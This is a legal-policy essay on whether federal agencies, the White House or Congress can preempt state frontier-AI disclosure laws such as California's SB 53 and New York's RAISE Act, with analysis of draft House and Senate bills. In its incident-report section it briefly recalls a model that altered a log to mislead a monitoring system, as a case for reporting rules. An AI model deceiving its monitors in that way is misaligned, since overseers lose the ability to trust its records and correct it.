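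Suppose the FCC required developers to publish a one-page summary of each frontier model and declared that no state could require more. A developer fined under SB 53 might cite that rule in its defence. The court would first ask whether Congress had authorized the rule, and would probably find that it had not. Even if the rule was authorized, the developer could comply with both laws by publishing the federal summary and the framework California requires, so it would still have to show how they conflicted. Its best precedent would be *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, and the Supreme Court held that a state could not hold a company liable for failing to install an airbag. The FCC could similarly argue that it had deliberately chosen a short disclosure. That argument might preempt SB 53's framework requirement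 but leave its whistleblower protections in force.

A federal disclosure standard would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, and courts would apply the same test to the FCC as to a state. The order treats compelled disclosure as a constitutional problem in section 4 but proposes to compel it in section 6. Courts could uphold a requirement to disclose a short list of facts and strike down one that calls for a risk assessment.

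The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has a somewhat better claim to collect information from AI developers. During the Biden administration, it tried to require reports from frontier developers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which authorizes the government to gather information about industry. That attempt was also controversial. A duty to report to Commerce would not by itself conflict with a duty to publish in California.

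### The FTC's theory of deceptive outputs

The FTC, which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, was due to issue a policy statement by March 11, 2026, but missed that deadline. It voted 2–0 to publish a draft and took comments until July 31.

According to the draft, consumers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, and companies encourage that expectation through express and implied claims about their products. A company may therefore deceive consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for an undisclosed ideological purpose. A state law that pushes companies to distort outputs this way would require what federal law forbids, and the draft concludes that federal law implicitly preempts the state law where they conflict. Its main example is Colorado's SB 24-205. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*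 that Colorado had already repealed that law.

The example was doubtful even before the repeal. Under FTC precedents, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Bullock, who considers the Colorado law bad, argues that it never required a false output. It prohibited only differential treatment that was already "unlawful", so it could have required a false output only if some other valid law did. A company could also avoid deceiving anyone by explaining how it had adjusted its system. As far as Bullock can tell, the FTC has never used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the commission had suggested almost the opposite, that selling a racially biased algorithm could itself be an unfair or deceptive practice.

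The theory has some force against a different kind of state law, one that requires a chatbot to give an answer its developer knows to be false and forbids the developer to tell users so. The developer could hardly obey both that law and the FTC Act, but few legislatures are likely to write one.

The theory mostly does not cover disclosure duties. Section 7 of the order concerns only state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", and a duty to publish a safety framework or list the sources of training data does not change a model's outputs. Telling the public more about a product usually makes deception less likely, and the FTC's own complaint is about purposes that companies do not disclose. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also forbid false statements about catastrophic risk, which is consistent with the federal ban on deception.

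A developer might argue that the frontier laws affect outputs through their enforcement provisions. If its framework says that its model will refuse to help with biological weapons, the state can penalize it for letting the model answer. But the developer chose and published that safeguard. A refusal to answer isn't a false statement, and breaking a published promise to customers is the sort of conduct the FTC has long treated as deceptive.

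The commission may have adopted a final version since July, but that would make little immediate difference, because a policy statement describes how an agency reads the law and generally can't preempt state laws on its own. Companies could cite it in court, but judges would give it only as much weight as its reasoning deserved.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The Accord calls for rigorous internal controls so that companies can make sure their technology works as planned and find and fix problems quickly (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The Justice Department cited the Accord in guidance for companies on December 3.

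The Accord does not preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over state law, but a company's promise to the President is not federal law, and no federal statute makes it so. The Accord also does not conflict with the state acts in practice, since a developer can maintain good internal controls and publish a description of them. A company that keeps its promises under the Accord must still file its reports in California.

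Someone arguing for a wider effect would probably cite *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. California required insurers to publish information about policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The President meanwhile reached agreements with Germany and other governments that favoured settling such claims through voluntary funds and negotiation. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that California's law interfered with the President's foreign policy and was preempted.

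In *Garamendi*, as here, a President preferred voluntary cooperation by companies and a state preferred compulsory disclosure. But the Court relied on the President's long-recognized power to settle claims with foreign governments. The Accord is an arrangement with companies about how they run their businesses, and a President has no comparable power over domestic commerce. In *Medellín*, the Court later read *Garamendi* narrowly, as part of a line of cases about settling international claims.

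The December guidance also makes field preemption harder to argue, because the Justice Department says there that it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment. A court can't easily infer that federal regulation leaves no room for state law when the federal government says it is not generally regulating the subject.

The federal government has one way to exempt a developer from part of SB 53 without new legislation, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the Defense Department bought a frontier model under a contract that forbade the developer to reveal how it had tested the model, the developer could leave that information out of the reports SB 53 requires. Voluntary commitments probably don't count as such a contract, because the government buys nothing and the companies can withdraw. To use the exception, an agency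 would have to write a contract term that made it impossible to comply with part of SB 53, and the developer would still have to comply with the rest.

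## What Congress can do to override state AI disclosure laws

Congress has the surest power to override state AI disclosure laws. It can regulate interstate commerce, and a valid federal statute overrides state law without further action by the President or an agency. Congress tried twice in 2025 and considered several proposals in 2026, but it had enacted none of them by early December 2026, so the state laws still stood.

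### How a preemption clause works

Congress usually displaces state law through an express clause. Courts start with the clause's wording, and since *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) they no longer presume that Congress meant to spare state law. Four features determine what a clause does:

- **Subject.** A clause about "AI" reaches many more laws than one about the development of AI models.
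- **Exceptions.** Most clauses spare laws that apply to every business, such as a ban on fraud.
- **Duration.** A clause can be permanent or end on a set date. Congress can't repeal a state's statute, so a state law would normally become enforceable again when the bar ended.
- **Floor or ceiling.** A floor lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does. A ceiling does not. Federal law has barred states since 1990 from requiring nutrition labels that aren't identical to the federal one.

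A moratorium is a ceiling that lasts for a set number of years. Congress can enact one with or without federal rules to replace the state laws.

### The failed attempts of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* quotes the moratorium as barring states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, but not laws that imposed documentation requirements specifically on AI. The moratorium would have made AB 2013 unenforceable before it took effect, along with SB 53, which California enacted that September. The bill did not create a federal disclosure duty to replace them.

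Supporters used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Senate rules exclude provisions from a budget bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental, and a ban on state AI laws has little effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. Under an early version, a state could lose its share of the BEAD programme. A later version applied to $500 million in new funds, although opponents argued that its wording still covered the rest of the programme's money.

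The rewrite changed what the moratorium would do, because a state could have refused the money and kept its AI laws.

A final compromise shortened the moratorium to five years and added exceptions, including one for child safety. The deal collapsed within days, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal after the deal failed.

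Later that year, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December for lack of support. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 about a week later.

### The proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations called the National Policy Framework. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard, while preserving some state powers. It also urged Congress to protect children, intellectual property and free speech, according to Levy. The recommendations have no legal force, and it is unclear from the phrase "undue burdens" whether a state duty to publish a safety framework should survive.

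On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would bar state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Federal duties would replace much of the state law that the draft barred. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the duties on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents closely followed the three state laws. Large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed auditor every six months.

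Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than no bill.

Obernolte and Trahan responded with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced it on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill limits preemption to three subjects related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It also drops the three-year limit, so its preemption would be permanent.

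In September, Senators Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relayed these terms from a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. The senators had not published the bill's text.

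By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). House plans in November took a different approach to preemption and would keep stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

### Which state duties would survive

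The table shows how the proposals would affect three disclosure duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a published safety framework and an incident report, and AB 2013 requires a training-data summary. The last column shows the effect of any federal floor, which is the approach in the November plans.

| State duty | June draft | July bill (FRONTIER Act) | September Senate draft | Federal floor |
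|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Displaced for three years; similar federal duty | Probably displaced; similar federal duty | Unknown without a text | Survives if at least as strict |
| Incident report | Displaced for three years; report to a federal centre | Probably displaced; report to the Commerce Department | Unknown without a text | Survives if at least as strict |
| Training-data summary | Displaced for three years, according to a sponsor; no similar federal duty | Probably survives | Unknown without a text | Survives |

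The June draft targets state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. It does not cover laws of general applicability or rules on what happens after deployment, including how companies distribute or offer their systems. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that many state laws, such as those on companion chatbots, would be unaffected, but that the three frontier laws could be preempted.

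Even under that draft, California could defend SB 53's transparency report as a condition on offering a model, because the report is due when a developer releases the model. Developers would answer that the report mostly describes testing and safeguards from before the release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the line between development and deployment to cause difficulty, because many state laws regulate both.

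#### The safety framework

The July bill is more precise about its subjects, but its failure to define the word "new" could cause a lawsuit. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas. California could argue that "new" refers to obligations created after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 in force. Developers would reply that "new" means additional to the federal duties, and that Congress had no reason to forbid states to "enforce" such laws if it meant to spare all the existing ones.

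The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the developers' reading, because it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. But judges start with the text, and they give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office if it conflicts with the text. Even under the developers' reading, a state might be able to enforce a duty identical to the federal one, as states can with nutrition labels.

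The bill also defines frontier transparency as the "disclosure" of information. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and comply with its framework as well as publish it. California could argue that only publication is a disclosure, so it may still make developers follow an unpublished plan. The argument is plausible, but the clause uses the phrase "with respect to", and courts often read such phrases broadly.

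For the same reason, the clause doesn't expressly cover the emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom proposed in November. A permanent ban on state disclosure rules could therefore still allow a more intrusive state rule about conduct. A developer could still argue that the shutdown power conflicted with the bill's system of federal emergency orders.

The timing creates another gap. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish their federal frameworks, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. If it displaced SB 53 immediately, developers could go up to a year with no legal duty to publish a framework. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal duty begins.

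The federal duty would also cover a somewhat different set of companies. SB 53's framework duty applies only to companies with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The July bill requires revenue of more than $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, both over three years. A heavily funded start-up with few customers could therefore be covered for the first time, while a company with high revenue but a smaller AI budget could be exempt.

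#### The incident report

Under both House texts, incident reports would go to the federal government. The June draft would give developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines match California's, but 15 days is longer than the 72 hours New York usually allows. Unlike the state laws, the draft would cover incidents in which nobody had been harmed, but it would leave out models that deceive their developers, which the states include.

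In the earlier example, a model altered a log to mislead a monitoring system. Under the June draft, the company would probably not have had to tell California or New York, and it would have had to tell the federal government only if the event counted as another kind of incident, such as a loss of control. The July bill restores the deception trigger, so the company would have to report the event to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and enforce the federal duties, which would preserve a role for both states but not their own deadlines and definitions.

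#### The training-data summary

The two House texts differ most on AB 2013. Trahan's office stated in a document that the June draft would preempt AB 2013, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office described the frontier safety laws as "federalized", a distinction that the draft itself doesn't make. "Federalized" fits the frontier safety laws better than AB 2013 because the draft included federal duties similar to theirs. The Future of Privacy Forum's account of the draft mentions no federal equivalent of AB 2013's duty to summarize training data.

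The July bill covers disclosures about a model's training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 mainly helps people judge a product and learn whether it used copyrighted or personal material, so it would probably survive. A developer could cite some supporters' claim that training data transparency helps guard against AI-assisted weapons, but a court would be unlikely to treat that as the subject of the whole law.

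#### Other duties and smaller developers

Some lesser-known state duties would be more likely to survive under the July bill than under the June draft. The July bill's three covered subjects don't include whistleblower protection or the disclosure of a developer's owners, which New York will require from January. The June draft could preempt New York's ownership rule because that rule forbids a company to develop a frontier model without a current ownership statement on file.

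The July bill also preempts some state rules without replacing them. Its federal duties apply only to developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold, but its preemption clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If researchers found that a smaller model could help someone make a biological weapon, a state could not require its developer to publish a safety framework, even though no federal rule did. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the preemption as limited to the issues that the federal framework itself addresses. That is accurate about the subjects covered, but the preemption also protects companies that the framework doesn't regulate.

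### Can Congress forbid state laws without replacing them?

The main constitutional objection to a bare moratorium comes from *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A federal statute had forbidden most states to authorize betting on sports, and New Jersey wanted to lift its own ban for casinos and racetracks. The Supreme Court struck the statute down. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or forbid them from doing so.

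The Court reasoned that this rule helps voters know which government to blame for a policy and stops Congress from shifting the cost of regulation to the states.

Most preemption clauses also sound like orders to states, so the Court in *Murphy* had to explain why they are valid. It said that a valid clause must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. The 1978 airline law met both conditions. Although it was worded as a ban on state rules about prices and routes, it effectively gave airlines a federal right to set these themselves, subject only to federal limits.

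A state challenging a moratorium would compare it to the betting statute. The state would argue that if Congress imposed no duties on AI developers, the moratorium would only tell state legislatures what they may not enact. It would also point out that airlines remained under federal supervision after 1978.

A moratorium would probably survive a constitutional challenge, particularly if Congress worded it as a protection for developers. It would give developers a federal right to build and offer models free of state AI rules, whereas the betting statute gave nobody a federal right to take bets. Developers would also remain subject to general federal law, including the ban on deceptive business practices. Congress has barred state taxes on internet access since 1998 without imposing a federal tax in their place. Some risk remains because the Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress can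 block state rules on a subject that has no federal rules.

The 2026 House texts largely avoid this problem because they regulate developers directly. A state could still raise *Murphy* where a text would displace a state law without replacing it, as the June draft would with AB 2013 and the July bill would with safety rules for smaller models. The July bill also gives state attorneys general a role, but they can choose whether to take part, so it doesn't violate the Supreme Court's rule in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress can't conscript state officials to run a federal programme.

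*Murphy* does not prevent Congress from offering a state money in return for changing its law, so the broadband version of the moratorium would instead have had to meet the same limits on federal grants as the broadband conditions in the President's order. Congress would at least have approved the moratorium's condition.

### Would a federal disclosure law face the same speech tests?

Unlike a moratorium alone, a federal duty to publish a safety framework compels speech, so courts would apply the same First Amendment tests to it as to SB 53.

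A federal disclosure requirement has failed under the First Amendment before. A 2010 statute required public companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state, in a report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and on their own websites, that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that requiring this statement violated the First Amendment. The court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test to advertising and point-of-sale labels, and said the statement would have failed that test anyway, partly because it implied that the companies were morally responsible for a war.

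The July bill repeats the features of SB 53 that are hardest to defend, including the duties to disclose risk thresholds and to justify material changes to the framework. The federal duty is more open to challenge in one respect, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every framework, while SB 53 leaves more of the content to the developer. If the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court adopted xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech, the federal duty would also be at risk.

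The federal government has some advantages in defending a disclosure law. It can draw on intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks to prove that a danger is real, which matters under both the *Central Hudson* test and strict scrutiny. A developer would also find it harder to block a federal law over trade secrets, because it can sue the United States for compensation, and the availability of such a suit ruled out an injunction in *Monsanto*. The dormant commerce clause does not limit Congress.

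If Congress passed the July bill and a court then struck down the federal duty to publish a framework, the preemption clause could survive, leaving developers with neither a state nor a federal duty to publish. The bill has no section on severability, but federal courts usually presume that the rest of a statute survives the loss of one part. A state could argue that Congress would not have displaced its law without replacing it, but it would have to overcome that presumption. Congress could remove this risk by providing that preemption ends for any subject on which a court blocks the federal duty.

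### How the state acts accept federal compliance

SB 53 and the RAISE Act can both let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must first designate the federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that then declares it will follow the federal standard but fails to meet it violates California law. The RAISE Act has a similar provision.

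These provisions would help developers most under a federal floor. Full preemption would make them unnecessary, because no state duty would remain. The provisions also depend on the state's agreement. New York might refuse to treat the June draft's 15-day deadline as equivalent to its own 72 hours, and either state might object to a federal list that left out deceptive models. Neither state's act lets federal compliance replace its safety framework or transparency report, so a developer could still have to satisfy three sets of rules for those documents.

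SB 53's clauses on federal preemption and federal contracts put no limit on what Congress can do.

### The case for one national rule and the case for state laws

Supporters of a national rule argue that developers release the same model everywhere, so they should face one set of requirements. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The federal government also has powers and expertise that states lack. Under the July bill, the Commerce Department would license auditors and could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most violations would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million per day.

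OpenAI published its own proposal two days before the June draft. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the proposal's central idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a federal statute. This would preserve much of what states have required while giving companies a single regulator.

Opponents fear that Congress would stop the states from improving on those requirements. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the June draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling". ARI does not reject all preemption, but wants it to be narrow and conditional. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

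States have also acted faster than Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as laboratories that tried several approaches and enacted the more modest ones, which could now serve as a blueprint for Congress. The House bills support this view, since they borrow heavily from SB 53. A permanent ceiling would make it harder to test the next idea in one state before applying it nationwide.

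The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier disclosures than for AI law in general. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York's March 2026 amendment brought the RAISE Act "neatly into alignment" with California's SB 53. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have created "what is essentially a national framework". The differences could grow, however, if more states passed their own laws.

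The argument for uniformity is strongest for incident reports, because one event can trigger several deadlines and a federal office is better placed to warn other developers and respond to a threat that crosses state lines. The argument is weaker for safety frameworks, because one detailed document can satisfy every state. For training data, the House texts offer no federal rule, so preempting AB 2013 would end the disclosure it requires. Congress could instead displace state duties only for the companies and subjects that a federal duty covers, and only once that duty has begun. This would give developers most of the benefits of a single rule without reducing the information the public now has.
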